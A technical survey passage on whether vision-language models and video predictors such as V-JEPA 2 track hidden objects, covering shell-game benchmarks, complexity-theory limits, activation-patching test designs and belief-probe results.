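d = mean(h | slot 2) − mean(h | slot 1)

Backgrounds, lighting and cup colours vary within both groups, so they mostly cancel out, and d contains what changes with the slot. The researcher then replaces h with h + αd in new clips, where α sets the strength, and checks whether answers move from slot 1 to slot 2. Assouel and colleagues did this for visible objects in still images, adding the difference between two objects' position IDs to the keys of the image patches so that the model would look up the wrong object.

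If steering works, the model uses that direction to produce its answer. A large enough push can disturb almost any network, though, so the test needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* compares its direction with 22 random ones when probing. When Mannes and colleagues switched off about 20 internal features tied to rows and columns, the position probe's accuracy fell from 99.7% to 22.9%, while switching off an equal number of random features left it at 99.1%. On a second measure of spatial structure, however, random features had the same effect as the row and column features when matched for how often and how strongly they were active. Without such matching, a random control could have no effect simply because it disturbs the model too little. If steering fails, the direction may still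 be the right one at another layer, or the model may represent the ball relative to the cups instead of by slot.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) altered the position embeddings of words so that a language model would treat them as being elsewhere in the text. If the model had linked each entity to its attribute by position, its answers should have switched. They barely changed, which is evidence that the model links entities to attributes by a label separate from position.

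### Objects that were never shown

For the hidden region, Xie and Alanwar reduce their comparison between a video predictor's output and possible worlds to one number. If ẑ is the prediction, their signed distance is

e = (‖ẑ − z_absent‖ − ‖ẑ − z_present‖) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖

where z_present and z_absent are the encoder's features for the same region with and without the object. A positive e means that the prediction is nearer the world with the object.

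This measure needs a control because a prediction may be closer to one world for reasons unrelated to memory. Xie and Alanwar therefore also run scenes in which no ball ever appears, and one model's first prediction was nearer the world with a ball 30% of the time. For containers, they use one control with a box that never held a ball and another with a ball that leaves the frame just as the box closes. The second control tests whether a positive result comes from having recently seen any ball. Memory is measured by how much the real case exceeds these controls. A null result shows only that the object is missing from the prediction. Other parts of the model may still represent it, and Xie and Alanwar did find the object in the encoder when it was missing from the prediction.

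### A game with a different answer for each account

None of these methods by itself distinguishes a stored position from an index. A probe that finds "slot 1" would succeed either way, because a model with an index can look up the slot. A patch can separate the accounts if the two inputs are chosen so that each account predicts a different answer. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) did this in *Mixing Mechanisms* for language models reading lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". They asked what Tim loves, then patched in the state from a question about Ann in a different list, where Ann comes second and loves pie. If the copied state encodes "the second pair", the answer becomes jam. If it encodes "Ann", the answer becomes ale, and if it points directly to the word "pie", the answer becomes pie. If the patch has no effect, the answer is still tea. The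 models used a mixture of all three mechanisms.

*Seeing to Generalize* (2026) uses similar pairs to separate retrieval by position from retrieval by content. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mirrored images to separate an object's absolute place from its order among other objects.

The same idea works for the shell game. In a hypothetical example, identical cups A, B and C stand in slots 1, 2 and 3. In the donor game, the ball is under B, and the cups in slots 1 and 2 swap places, which moves the ball to slot 1. In the recipient game, the ball is under C, and the cups in slots 2 and 3 swap places, which moves the ball to slot 2 and cup B to slot 3. After these swaps, the researcher copies the donor's ball state into the recipient, and then the recipient's cups in slots 1 and 2 swap places.

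If the ball state is a stored position, the last swap changes the recipient's patched value from slot 1 to slot 2, and the model answers slot 2. If it is an index for cup B, the model answers slot 3, where cup B still is. If the patch has no effect, the model answers slot 1, where the recipient's own ball has just moved under cup C. We would expect this last result if the model re-reads the ball's path from the video when the question arrives.

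One final swap isn't enough, because several other methods give the same answers. Repeating the test with each of the three possible final swaps separates some of them:

| What the model does | Final swap 1 and 2 | Final swap 1 and 3 | Final swap 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates a stored position at each swap | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Follows a chain of features forward, always to the nearest cup | 2 | 3 | 1 |
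| Looks up an index, with one label for each cup | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Keeps the ball's starting slot and applies the recipient's swaps at the question | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Re-reads the path from the recipient's video at the question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Looks up a single label that means "the cup with the ball" | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reports the frozen position where the ball was last seen | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Repeats the donor's finished answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

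Because the cups look the same, a running chain of features behaves like a stored position. The copied state leads the model to the nearest cup, which is the one now in slot 1. Showing each swap as a diagram instead of a movement would separate the two accounts, because the chain would have no motion to follow. This test requires that the model can still solve the game in that form.

The starting slot causes a similar problem for the index. Cup B started in slot 2, so if the copied information is "started in slot 2" and the model applies the recipient's swaps to it, the model will end at cup B. The test would also miss an index that is a single label meaning "the cup with the ball", because the label is the same in both games and copying it changes nothing. The attention knockout described above helps with both problems. If the question can attend only to the last frame, a model that attached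 a label to a cup during the video can still find that cup, but a model that has to apply the swaps or re-read the path after the question cannot.

A null result can also come from patching the wrong layer or tokens. Patching too few activations might miss a second copy of the ball's state, while patching too many would copy the donor's cups along with its ball. An index for cup B would then lead to slot 1, where B stands in the donor, and the model would answer as if it stored positions. To find the ball's part of the state, the researcher can run the donor's swaps again with the ball under another cup and copy only the activations that change.

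Other checks are needed to tell a real shift from damage. Copying in noise of the same size should produce no consistent pattern, and copying in a state from another game where the ball is also under C in slot 2 should leave the answer unchanged. Since a model may prefer the middle slot, the test should also be repeated with the cups and slots relabelled in every possible way. Moving all three cups sideways in the recipient's frame would show whether "slot 1" means a place on the screen or the leftmost cup.

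The test can't detect re-identification when the cups are identical, but a variant with four differently coloured cups can. In the donor, cup B is green, the ball is under it, and B moves from slot 2 to slot 1 as before. In the recipient, cup B is yellow and cup D, in slot 4, is green. The ball is again under C. Slots 2 and 3 change places, the researcher copies in the donor's ball state, and then slots 1 and 2 change places. The model should answer slot 2 if the copied state stores a position, slot 3 if it is an index for cup B, and slot 1 if the copy has no effect. A model that remembers "the ball is under the green cup" and looks for that cup in the last frame will answer slot 4. If cup B were green in both games, re-identification and the index would both predict slot 3.

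If the model answers slot 4, the copied state includes the cup's colour and the model relies on it, though the model may also have other information. An object file, which holds both a place and a colour, could produce the same answer if the model follows colour when the two conflict. A model that uses a chain of features would search near slot 1 for something green and find nothing, so its answer is harder to predict.

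The test requires a model that can play the game. Liu and Lee found that the models they tested were near chance with identical cups, and Ye and colleagues found that newer models still guess when they have to answer directly. Models that first reason in writing do better on short games, but they can record the ball's position in their text, where a reader can look it up. The best candidates are models trained to track the ball internally. Ye and colleagues copied part of such a model's state from one game into another, but they measured only how often the answer switched to the first game's answer.

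## Shell games with identical cups: what they require and how models score

The patching test needs a model that can play a shell game, and a model's score on the game can rule out some of the accounts before any patching. If the cups are identical, a model can't find the ball by re-identifying its cup, because nothing in the last frame distinguishes that cup from the others, and the right answer depends on how the cups moved.

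### VET-Bench

Liu and Lee built their test set, VET-Bench, on this principle. It has 50 cup games and 50 card games, in which a queen turns face down beside two other cards before the shuffle. Each clip shows three objects and lasts about 12 seconds, with five two-second swaps. The model chooses between left, middle and right, so guessing scores 33.3%. No single frame shows that a swap is taking place, whereas another benchmark, VideoReasonBench, draws an arrow between the two cups being swapped. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% on VideoReasonBench and close to chance on VET-Bench.

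Liu and Lee require frames to be close enough together in time for the nearest match to be the right one. Their condition is 2d < Δ, where d is the farthest any object moves between consecutive frames and Δ is the smallest distance between any two objects. If the cups stay at least 10 cm apart and none moves more than 4 cm between frames, then in the next frame each cup is within 4 cm of its old place and every other cup is at least 6 cm from that place, so the nearest cup is the right one. A model that samples too few frames loses this guarantee. VET-Bench makes each swap last two seconds so that one frame per second, the rate at which some models sample video, is just enough.

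### The Perception Test without its cues

Liu and Lee checked how many of the filmed cup games in the Perception Test require tracking. Of the 3,525 videos in its test split, 189 show cup games. Some contain cues that could reveal the answer, such as distinctive or transparent cups, and two end with leftover frames of someone lifting the cups. Removing clips with such cues left 107, of which 65 had exactly three cups and at least one swap. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full dataset, 36.45% on the 107 clips and 30.77% on the 65.

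The fall from 80% doesn't measure the effect of appearance cues alone, because the full dataset is a wider set of clips. Some cup games in the Perception Test have only two cups, and some have no swaps. The last figure also comes from only 20 right answers out of 65, which is compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 42%. Even so, it is far below 80%, and the other four models that Liu and Lee tested on the 65 clips scored between 34% and 42%.

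### One swap is enough to fail

Every model that Liu and Lee tested on VET-Bench in early 2026 scored near chance, whether or not it reasoned in writing first. Gemini-3-Pro wrote out logically sound lists of swaps, but it often named the wrong cups or included swaps that never happened.

With no swaps, most models were nearly perfect, including some that answered immediately. A single swap cut their accuracy sharply, and with more swaps it was soon no better than guessing. Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash did badly even with no swaps, because they often described a long series of imaginary ones. When Liu and Lee asked them where the ball was at the start of the video instead of the end, they were nearly perfect.

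A model can score near 33% without guessing if it always reports the last place where the ball was visible. With three cups, three different pairs can swap. One swap leaves the ball where it was, and each of the other two moves it to a different slot. If all three are equally likely, the ball is equally likely to be in any slot after one or more swaps. Some failures look like this. Liu and Lee print wrong answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, Kimi-K2.5 and Doubao-Seed-1.8. All three give the ball's opening position, and two give as the reason that the cups had returned to where they started.

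A few printed answers can't show how common this is, but a game with two cups could. An odd number of swaps always moves the ball, so a model that never updates the ball's position would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. The right baseline depends on the rules. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) uses five identical cups in a row and swaps only neighbours. If every neighbouring pair and every starting slot is equally likely, always naming the starting slot is right 60% of the time after one swap, compared with 20% for random guessing. The paper therefore compares its models with a baseline that uses only the starting slot and the number of swaps.

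### Tracking as composing permutations

A permutation is a rule that says where each slot's contents go. Each swap is a permutation, and the whole game is the permutation that results from applying the swaps in order. Suppose that slots 1 and 2 change places, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again:

| | Cup that began in 1 | Cup that began in 2 | Cup that began in 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 and 2 swap | 2 | 1 | 3 |
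| After 2 and 3 swap | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| After 1 and 2 swap | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Together the three swaps exchange the cups in slots 1 and 3. The order matters because if the first two swaps happened in the opposite order, a ball from slot 1 would be in slot 2 instead of slot 3 after those two swaps. A system can still merge the last two swaps into one permutation before processing the first, because grouping doesn't change the result.

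Liu and Lee use complexity classes to measure how hard it is to track identical objects. NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input length. TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if each gate can count any number of inputs. Earlier work showed that a fixed-depth transformer that answers immediately can do no more than TC0 circuits. Liu and Lee prove that tracking k identical objects is NC1-complete for any fixed k of five or more, meaning it is in NC1 and at least as hard as every other problem there.

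The proof that the task lies in NC1 uses the continuity condition, under which each cup's nearest match in the next frame is always the right one. A small circuit can therefore find the permutation between each frame and the next. Other circuits then merge neighbouring permutations in pairs, repeating until one remains, which takes about ten rounds for a video of 1,000 frames.

The proof that tracking identical objects is as hard as any problem in NC1 starts from a problem already known to be that hard, which is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbours among five objects returns every object to its starting place. Each swap becomes a stretch of video in which one object moves up, across and down into its neighbour's place while the neighbour moves down, across and up into the empty one. The two paths stay well apart, and the steps are short enough to meet the continuity condition.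 A system that could track the objects in every such video could therefore solve the original problem. A shell game that follows only one ball is no easier, because five answers, one for each starting slot, would show whether every object had returned.

If each object looks different, a system can re-identify the target by searching the last frame. It can check every object in that frame at once, so a longer game is no harder. Liu and Lee place this version in AC0, a complexity class weaker than TC0.

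The same limit applies to some models that are not transformers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that S4 and Mamba, two well-known state-space models, also fall within TC0 and cannot compose permutations in general, even though they read a sequence step by step and carry a state forward, as a shell game seems to require. According to the paper, a minimal change to the design removes the limit.

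### What the theorem leaves unexplained

The conclusion for transformers depends on TC0 being smaller than NC1, which Liu and Lee describe as a widely held conjecture. It also applies only to games of unlimited length. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* notes that a transformer can handle such problems if its depth grows with the logarithm of input length. Merging swaps in pairs takes three rounds for a five-swap game and four for a 16-swap game, while even a small VLM such as Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers.

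The theorem also doesn't cover three cups, the number in VET-Bench, and with three cups there is a shortcut. Number the slots 1, 2 and 3, and count in threes, so that 0 is the same as 3 and 4 is the same as 1. Swapping slots a and b sends a ball in slot x to slot a + b − x. If x₀ is the starting slot and sᵢ is the sum of the two slot numbers in swap i, then after n swaps the ball is in slot

xₙ = sₙ − sₙ₋₁ + sₙ₋₂ − … ± x₀ (counting in threes)

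For the worked example with the ball starting in slot 1, this gives 3 − 5 + 3 − 1 = 0, which is slot 3, as in the table. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can add up a long list at once, so a three-cup game of any length doesn't require one step per swap. A model that computed this sum when the question arrived would never have to represent the ball's position midway through the game.

So the theorem can't explain why models fail with three cups, especially after one swap, where there is nothing to compose. Liu and Lee suggest another reason, that the rule is hard to learn from final answers alone. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500 cup games, giving it only the right answer to each, and its loss was still at chance level after 60 passes through the data. Ye and colleagues got better results by training Qwen3.5-4B, with its design unchanged, to name the ball's position throughout the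 video as well as at the end. Answering in one token, it reached 100% on both VET-Bench games, but it scored only 37% on games with 16 swaps.

Liu and Lee also speculate that people get around the limit by moving their eyes, which would update the state at every step much as written reasoning does. But the people in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiments tracked their targets while looking at a fixed point. Shifts of attention without eye movements could still update the state, though those experiments gave evidence against the simplest version of this idea.

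### Reading the swaps and combining them

A model can fail a filmed shell game because it misreads the swaps or because it doesn't combine them correctly. Cohen and Mooney (2025) tested the two steps separately in *MET-Bench*. They told models in text which of three shells the ball started under, then gave them ten swaps, either in text ("1 swap 2") or as ten still images that each showed two shells changing places. When models had to answer at once, they scored close to 33% in both forms, about what guessing would achieve, so their failure to answer directly is not specific to vision.

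With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o scored 98.2% on the text version but 36.6% on the images, even though it could correctly name the swap in every image. When it first translated the images into text and then reasoned over the text, it scored 98.2% again. GPT-4o could do both steps but didn't combine them when given the images directly. Later reasoning models did better on the images, with Claude 4.5 Opus scoring 100% and GPT-5.2 scoring 99%.

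Cohen and Mooney also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning. Training on text raised its score on text from 37.6% to 92.2%, but it then scored 27.4% on images. Training on images raised its score on images to 90.4%, but it then scored 39.4% on text. What the model learned evidently depended on the form of the input. Liao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *SpaMEM*, which uses simulated homes where a program adds, places and removes objects. The models did fairly well with a written history of earlier states and much worse with only the images.

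The still images also distinguish tracking by stored position from tracking by feature trajectory, because they show no movement to follow. A model that solves this version must have read which shells changed places and applied a rule.

### Scores in late 2026

In November 2026, Ye and colleagues tested current models on VET-Bench and the still-image game, and added longer versions of both. "Thinking" means the model reasons in writing before it answers.

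| System | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Still images, 10 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, direct answer | 32% | 38% | 42% | 36.4% | 32% |
| GPT-6 Sol, direct answer | 30% | 26% | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, thinking | 96% | 100% | 34% | 97.6% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Sol, thinking | 84% | 92% | 78% | 99% | 97% |
| Molmo2, writing out a trajectory | 92% | 90% | 70% | 33.6% | 33% |
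| VLM with an external tracker | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | not tested | not tested |

Direct answers were still near chance. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol did well on short games when they could think first, using an average of 984 and 608 tokens per VET-Bench video, respectively, but Claude Opus 5.5 fell to chance on long games.

That fall is too steep to come from small errors adding up. If every swap carried the same small risk of losing the ball for good, 96% at five swaps would imply about 88% at 16, but the observed score was 34%. Sampling too few frames from a longer video could be part of the reason, but not all of it, because Claude Opus 5.5 also fell to 40% on 50 still images, which need no sampling. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, scored higher on 50 swaps shown as still images (97%) than on five swaps shown as video (84%), which suggests that most of its mistakes on video came from misreading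 the motion.

Yang and colleagues reported the best result for a general-purpose model in an October 2026 paper that tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on the cups and 96% on the cards, and GPT-6.1 scored 100% on both. On the 107 real cup games from the Perception Test, GPT-5.5 scored 68.2% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. Open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench, and their reasoning versions did no better.

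Both sets of videos were public before OpenAI trained GPT-6.1, so the model could have memorised them. To check, Yang and colleagues tested it on 56 card games that they had rendered themselves and never released, and it solved them all. It still got 91.3% of the real cup games right when they mirrored the videos from left to right. These results make it unlikely that GPT-6.1 relied on memorised answers, but they don't show how it would do on the 16-swap games, which Ye and colleagues did not test it on.

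GPT-6.1 used an average of 125 reasoning tokens per real cup game, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5. It may track the ball mostly inside the network, but 125 tokens are also enough to write down the ball's slot after each of several swaps, so we can't tell from the token count alone.

### Positions written out as text

Liu and Lee made Molmo2, an open model, write out the object's position. Molmo2 has extensive training in following objects in video, and when asked to track something, it lists times and coordinates at half-second intervals. But when asked where the queen ended up, it gave a one-word answer, with accuracy at chance level.

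They fine-tuned it on about 300 text examples with no video. Each example contained a question, a made-up trajectory and the matching answer, and the training signal came only from the answer. The model learned to read off the last coordinate of a trajectory, and it used its existing tracking ability to produce the trajectory. Each training pass took three minutes on one graphics processor, and the fine-tuning raised accuracy on VET-Bench from near chance to 91%.

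This system stores the position as a pair of numbers in the text and updates it every half second. The text doesn't show how the model finds each new pair, but its errors are typically sudden jumps in the trajectory from one identical object to another, as would happen if it followed a chain of nearest matches. Its score also fell to 33.6% on still images, which fits this explanation because they have no motion to follow, although the unfamiliar input could also be to blame. Yang and colleagues found that it returned to chance (32.7%) on real cup games, so the skill doesn't carry over from rendered clips to filmed ones.

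A model's answer doesn't always come from its written reasoning. In the cases Liu and Lee show, when Molmo2's last coordinate is wrong, its answer is wrong too. A stronger test would be to change that coordinate by hand and see whether the answer changes to match.

### Positions from an external tracker

Yang and colleagues' system uses the VLM only to pick the ball's cup at the start, and a tracking program, SAM 2.1, then follows the cups. With Qwen3-VL-8B or Qwen3-VL-32B as the VLM, the system solved every VET-Bench game, while the same models had scored 28% to 38% on their own. On real cup games, it scored 51.4% and 52.3%. Most errors came from choosing the wrong cup at the start or losing a cup when hands crossed in front of it.

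Yang and colleagues tested what the VLM contributes. When they kept the tracks the same but asked Qwen3-VL-8B where the ball was at the end instead of just after it disappeared, its accuracy on the cup game fell from 100% to 28%. When they gave it the correct facts from the tracker as text and showed it the shuffled video again, accuracy fell to 38%, because the model relied on its own interpretation of the video instead of the correct answer in its prompt.

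GPT-6.1 was 92.5% accurate on real cup games by itself, but 71.0% accurate when it had to rely on the pipeline, which combines SAM 2.1's tracks with GPT-6.1's choice of cup.

### Objects out of view in real footage

Yang and colleagues know of only one benchmark with real footage in which a hidden object moves among containers that look alike, the Perception Test's cup games. *Long Time No See* (Ma, Ban and colleagues, 2026) tests a more common situation with BEYOND3D, a benchmark of kitchen videos from cameras that people wore while cooking. Each main question concerns an object that the wearer has picked up, put down somewhere else and then lost from view. To establish that an object was out of view, Ma and colleagues projected its known 3D position into the current camera image and checked whether a wall or cupboard blocked the line of sight. They then inspected all 1,000 selected cases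 by hand. The object is outside the picture in 900 cases and behind something in the other 100.

Each case has eight kinds of question, such as when the object was last visible, which counter or appliance is nearest to it, and in which direction it lies from the camera. Another 1,000 control questions about visible objects bring the total to 9,000. The best of nine models, Qwen-3.6-27B, averaged 42.2%, compared with 29.7% for guessing. The best score was 31.9% without any video and 35.2% with only the last frame. All nine models have open weights, so the results don't show how GPT-6.1 or Claude Opus 5.5 would do.

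Accuracy fell from 40.4% when the object had been out of sight for up to ten seconds to 31.9% after more than half a minute. Part of the difficulty was finding when the wearer had moved the object. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen-3.6-27B the exact time, its answers improved on every kind of question about the object's location. General knowledge also inflates some scores. One model correctly named the nearest counter or appliance 41.3% of the time without any video, against 22.7% by chance, probably because things like milk usually go in the fridge.

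Low scores on BEYOND3D show that models often fail to find or use an object's last location, but they can't show whether a model would update an object's position under a moving cup. The objects lie still after their last move, so a model can name the right counter from a stored position that it never updates. To give the direction from the camera, it must also account for how the wearer has turned since then. Most of the objects look different from one another, so a model could instead search the earlier frames when the question arrives, without having stored anything specific about the object.

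Success at shell games doesn't carry over to every question about hidden objects. *TOC-Bench* (2026) uses tracks of individual objects in real videos to create questions, such as how often an object disappears. In Yang and colleagues' tests, GPT-6.1 answered 52.5% of these correctly, compared with about 30% for guessing. Giving it a list of the times when each object was visible, taken from the external tracker, raised its score to 57.7%.

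### What a score can rule out

Each way of answering predicts a pattern of scores across different versions of the game:

| What the model does | Different cups, filmed swaps | Identical cups, no swaps | Identical cups, filmed swaps | Identical cups, still images of swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the right cup by its appearance | Right | Chance | Chance | Chance |
| Reports the last place where the ball was visible | Chance | Right | Chance | Chance |
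| Follows a chain of features to the nearest cup | Right | Right | Right | Chance |
| Keeps an index on the cup | Right | Right | Right | Depends on how the index stays attached |
| Updates a stored position at every swap | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Keeps the starting slot and the swaps, and combines them at the question | Right | Right | Right | Right |

GPT-6.1's perfect score on VET-Bench rules out that it solved the test by matching appearance or by storing the object's starting position and never updating it. GPT-6 Sol scored 97% on 50 still images, which rules out matching each cup to the nearest one in the next image for that game, though it could still do this on video. Some models are nearly perfect when there are no swaps and at chance when there are. Their results are consistent with either storing the starting position without updating it or looking back at the opening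 frames when asked the question.

High scores can't show more than this, because the last two rows of the table are the same. A model that updates the ball's slot after each of five swaps gives the same answers as one that adds up the swaps at the end, and as one with an index whenever the cups move continuously. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B answered wrongly in most games even when its prompt included the correct position, so a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the position.

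Telling the remaining accounts apart requires examining a model's activations, which is difficult for the models with the best scores. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6.1 through OpenAI's public interface, which returns answers and token counts but no activations.

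## What video predictors keep of a hidden object

Researchers can't ask a video predictor where a ball is, but they can inspect what it predicts for the place where the ball should be, because several predictors have public weights. Most of the evidence comes from V-JEPA 2, which has Large, Huge and Giant versions. In training, blocks called tube masks cover about 90% of the frame and stay in place for the whole clip.

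Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, used the prediction errors of the first V-JEPA to measure surprise. The model predicted the features of a clip's next frames from its opening frames, and surprise was the distance between those predictions and the features of the actual frames. They tested it on IntPhys, a set of paired clips in which one obeys physics and the other doesn't, as when a ball rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The impossible clip had the higher surprise score 98% of the time.

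Such a score could mean that V-JEPA represents hidden objects, but it gives only one result per pair of clips and doesn't show what the prediction contained while the object was out of sight. Garrido and colleagues also found that both V-JEPA and people were less accurate when the impossible event happened behind an occluder.

### The belief probe

Xie and Alanwar built a test that determines, for each moment an object is hidden, which of two possible worlds the model's prediction resembles more. They call it a belief probe, but "belief" here means only this resemblance. Unlike the linear probes described earlier, the test needs no training.

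The test starts with a rendered clip of a ball moving along a row at 24 pixels per second, with up to four rectangles moving elsewhere in the picture. At a chosen moment the clip splits into two versions, and the ball keeps moving in one but vanishes in the other. Their pixels differ only in the band along which the ball would travel after the split.

The encoder receives the clip with that band removed from the split onwards. Its input still includes everything outside the band, and the ball is visible for four frames, about half a second, before the split. The predictor infers the missing features from this input. The encoder then processes both complete versions of the clip to give the band's features with and without the ball.

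Each V-JEPA 2 token covers two frames (0.27 seconds), so the comparison can be made once every two frames. At each step, Xie and Alanwar look at the tokens around the place the ball should have reached and record whether the prediction is closer to the features with the ball. They then calculate the fraction of the 60 scenes in which it is closer.

The fraction doesn't measure how much closer a prediction is to one set of features than to the other. The signed distance e, defined in the section on probing, does. If a prediction is 1.0 away from the empty features and 0.9 away from the features with the ball, and the two sets of features are 0.5 apart, then e = (1.0 − 0.9) / 0.5 = 0.2. At e = 0 the prediction is equally far from both.

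A model without memory wouldn't necessarily score 0.5, because if it fills the band with background, its prediction will almost always be closer to the empty world. The floor is therefore the score on clips in which no ball ever appears. Xie and Alanwar run an exit control here too, in which the ball leaves the picture just as the encoder stops receiving the band.

### What the released models keep

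The table gives the fraction of scenes in which the prediction was closer to the world with the ball, by seconds since the ball was last visible.

| | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s | 1.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball, Large | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Moving ball, Huge | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Moving ball, Giant | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| No ball, moving-ball mask, Huge | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
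| Stationary ball, Large | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Stationary ball, Huge | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Stationary ball, Giant | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| No ball, stationary-ball mask, Huge | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three released models drop a moving ball from the prediction after one step, whatever the ball's size. They do better with a stationary ball, but still don't keep its position reliably. From 0.53 seconds on, Huge keeps the ball in 41% of scenes on average, Large in 16% and Giant in 13%. Keeping a stationary ball should be easy, because when Xie and Alanwar simply reused the encoder's last visible features as the prediction, the result was closer to the ball in 97–98% of scenes.

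The ball doesn't vanish from the prediction completely, though. For a moving ball, Huge's signed distance falls from +0.014 to −0.030 in the first step, and this small change is enough to take the fraction from 0.92 to 0.00. With no ball in the clip, the value is −0.094. Prediction errors of every kind compress e, so Xie and Alanwar also measure how far the prediction lies along the line from the empty world to the world with the ball:

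α = (ẑ − z_absent) · (z_present − z_absent) / ‖z_present − z_absent‖²

This measure is 0 for the empty world and 1 for the world with the ball. After 0.53 seconds, it is 0.43 for Huge, 0.14 for the clip with no ball, and 0.87 for the copy of the last view. After 2.93 seconds, the values are 0.33, 0.13, and 0.53. The exit control stays within 0.03 of the clip with no ball, so the trace doesn't just reflect that a ball was recently in the scene.

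The trace doesn't show whether the model has accounted for the ball's motion. The ball travels about 26 pixels in 1.07 seconds, and the two larger balls are 32 and 64 pixels wide, so their old and new positions overlap. A weak copy of the old view would leave some trace at the new position too.

### Filling in from the surroundings

Xie and Alanwar suggest that the predictor fills the band from its surroundings at the same instant. Tube masks leave a block's neighbours visible, so a model can often complete the block without using earlier frames. They tested this by making the band visible again for the last four frames, with the ball in it. A model that used the frames before and after the gap could have placed the ball in between. Only the last hidden step changed, and only from 0.00 to 0.15.

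This kind of filling in can work well on still images. *The JEPA Predictor* (2026) uses the predictor of I-JEPA, an earlier image model, to complete pictures with 25%, 56% or 77% of their area covered, and finds that the completed features help a linear probe classify the pictures. A still image has no earlier frames, so the predictor must be using the visible patches around the gap. A ball inside a textured band can't be completed that way, because nothing next to the band indicates that the ball is there.

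The test also differs from V-JEPA 2's training because it hides the band only after the split and leaves the rest of the picture visible. To match training more closely, Xie and Alanwar covered the block ahead of the ball in every frame and let the ball approach it for 2.1 seconds. One step after the ball entered the covered block, Large scored 0.08, Huge 0.52 and Giant 0.33, and none scored above 0.30 at any later step.

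They then hid a random 90% of the remaining picture as well, apart from the ball's approach. Large and Giant still lost the ball after one step. Huge kept it for over a second, scoring 1.00, 0.87, 0.95, 0.87 and 0.90 before dropping to 0.27, while the clip with no ball scored 0.70 and then 0.02. With little of the surrounding picture left to fill in from, Huge used the ball's earlier frames. The comparison has only two worlds, so it doesn't show whether Huge represented the ball as moving. It also doesn't explain why Large and Giant didn't use the earlier frames.

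### The encoder has the information

Xie and Alanwar show that in rendered scenes the encoder does register the ball, so a failure to encode it can't explain why it is missing from the prediction. A linear probe on the encoder's tokens detects the ball with an accuracy of 1.00, even when its radius is four pixels. When a box closes over the ball and moves on, whether the ball is inside can still be decoded from the box's tokens, with accuracy between 0.91 and 1.00 over the next 3.5 seconds.

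In matched clips where the box opens again, the prediction was closer to the version with the ball than to the one without it in 5% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 2% after 1.07 seconds and none after that. To check this comparison, Xie and Alanwar applied a probe trained on the encoder's features to the predictor's output. It found the ball in 2% of scenes after 0.53 seconds and in none later. Yet a new probe trained on the predictor's output could tell clips with a ball in the box from the controls at least 99% of the time. The output therefore depends on what happened earlier, but it doesn't change in the way a ball would change it.

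A probe can find the box's contents, but the rest of the model barely uses this information. The probe's success also doesn't show that the encoder maintains a state, because V-JEPA 2's encoder lets every token attend to every frame in its window. A token for the box at the end can therefore read the frames before the box closed. This requires linking the late box to the early one, which a chain of features or an index could do. But with only one box in the scene, the model could succeed without tracking which box it was.

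### Moving, static or gone

To test whether the model freezes the hidden ball's position or updates it, Xie and Alanwar add a third, static world, in which the ball stopped where it was last visible, and record which of the three worlds is closest to the prediction.

The third world is essential because a frozen ball can pass the two-world test. The copy of the last view, which doesn't move the ball, was closer to the world with a moving ball than to the empty one in 92% of scenes after 0.53 seconds, 58% after 1.07 and 62% after 1.87. Xie and Alanwar call the time a model keeps the ball its carry-over, which lasts as long as the fraction is at least 0.5 and the control is below 0.5. A carry-over of one or two seconds is therefore no evidence that the model updates the ball's position.

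From 0.8 seconds on, the released Huge model's prediction was nearest to the empty world in 60–97% of decisions. Xie and Alanwar then trained its predictor further on 59,000 clips of people and robots handling objects. Half the training batches used temporally partial masks, which hide a block from some random moment to the end of the clip. Other batches hid everything after some moment or used tube masks. After 20,000 steps, the carry-over for a moving ball was 1.1 seconds, and the model kept a stationary ball for the whole test. But after 0.8 seconds, its prediction was nearest to the static world in 77% of scenes and to the moving world in only 18%. The prediction was most often nearest to the static world until 2.4 seconds, when the ball disappeared from it.

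The predictor learned in training to leave the ball where it was last seen. Xie and Alanwar think it learned this because covered objects in the videos usually stay where they were. Keane and Pylyshyn similarly found that people recovered objects best at the place where they had vanished, though those people were tracking several objects at once.

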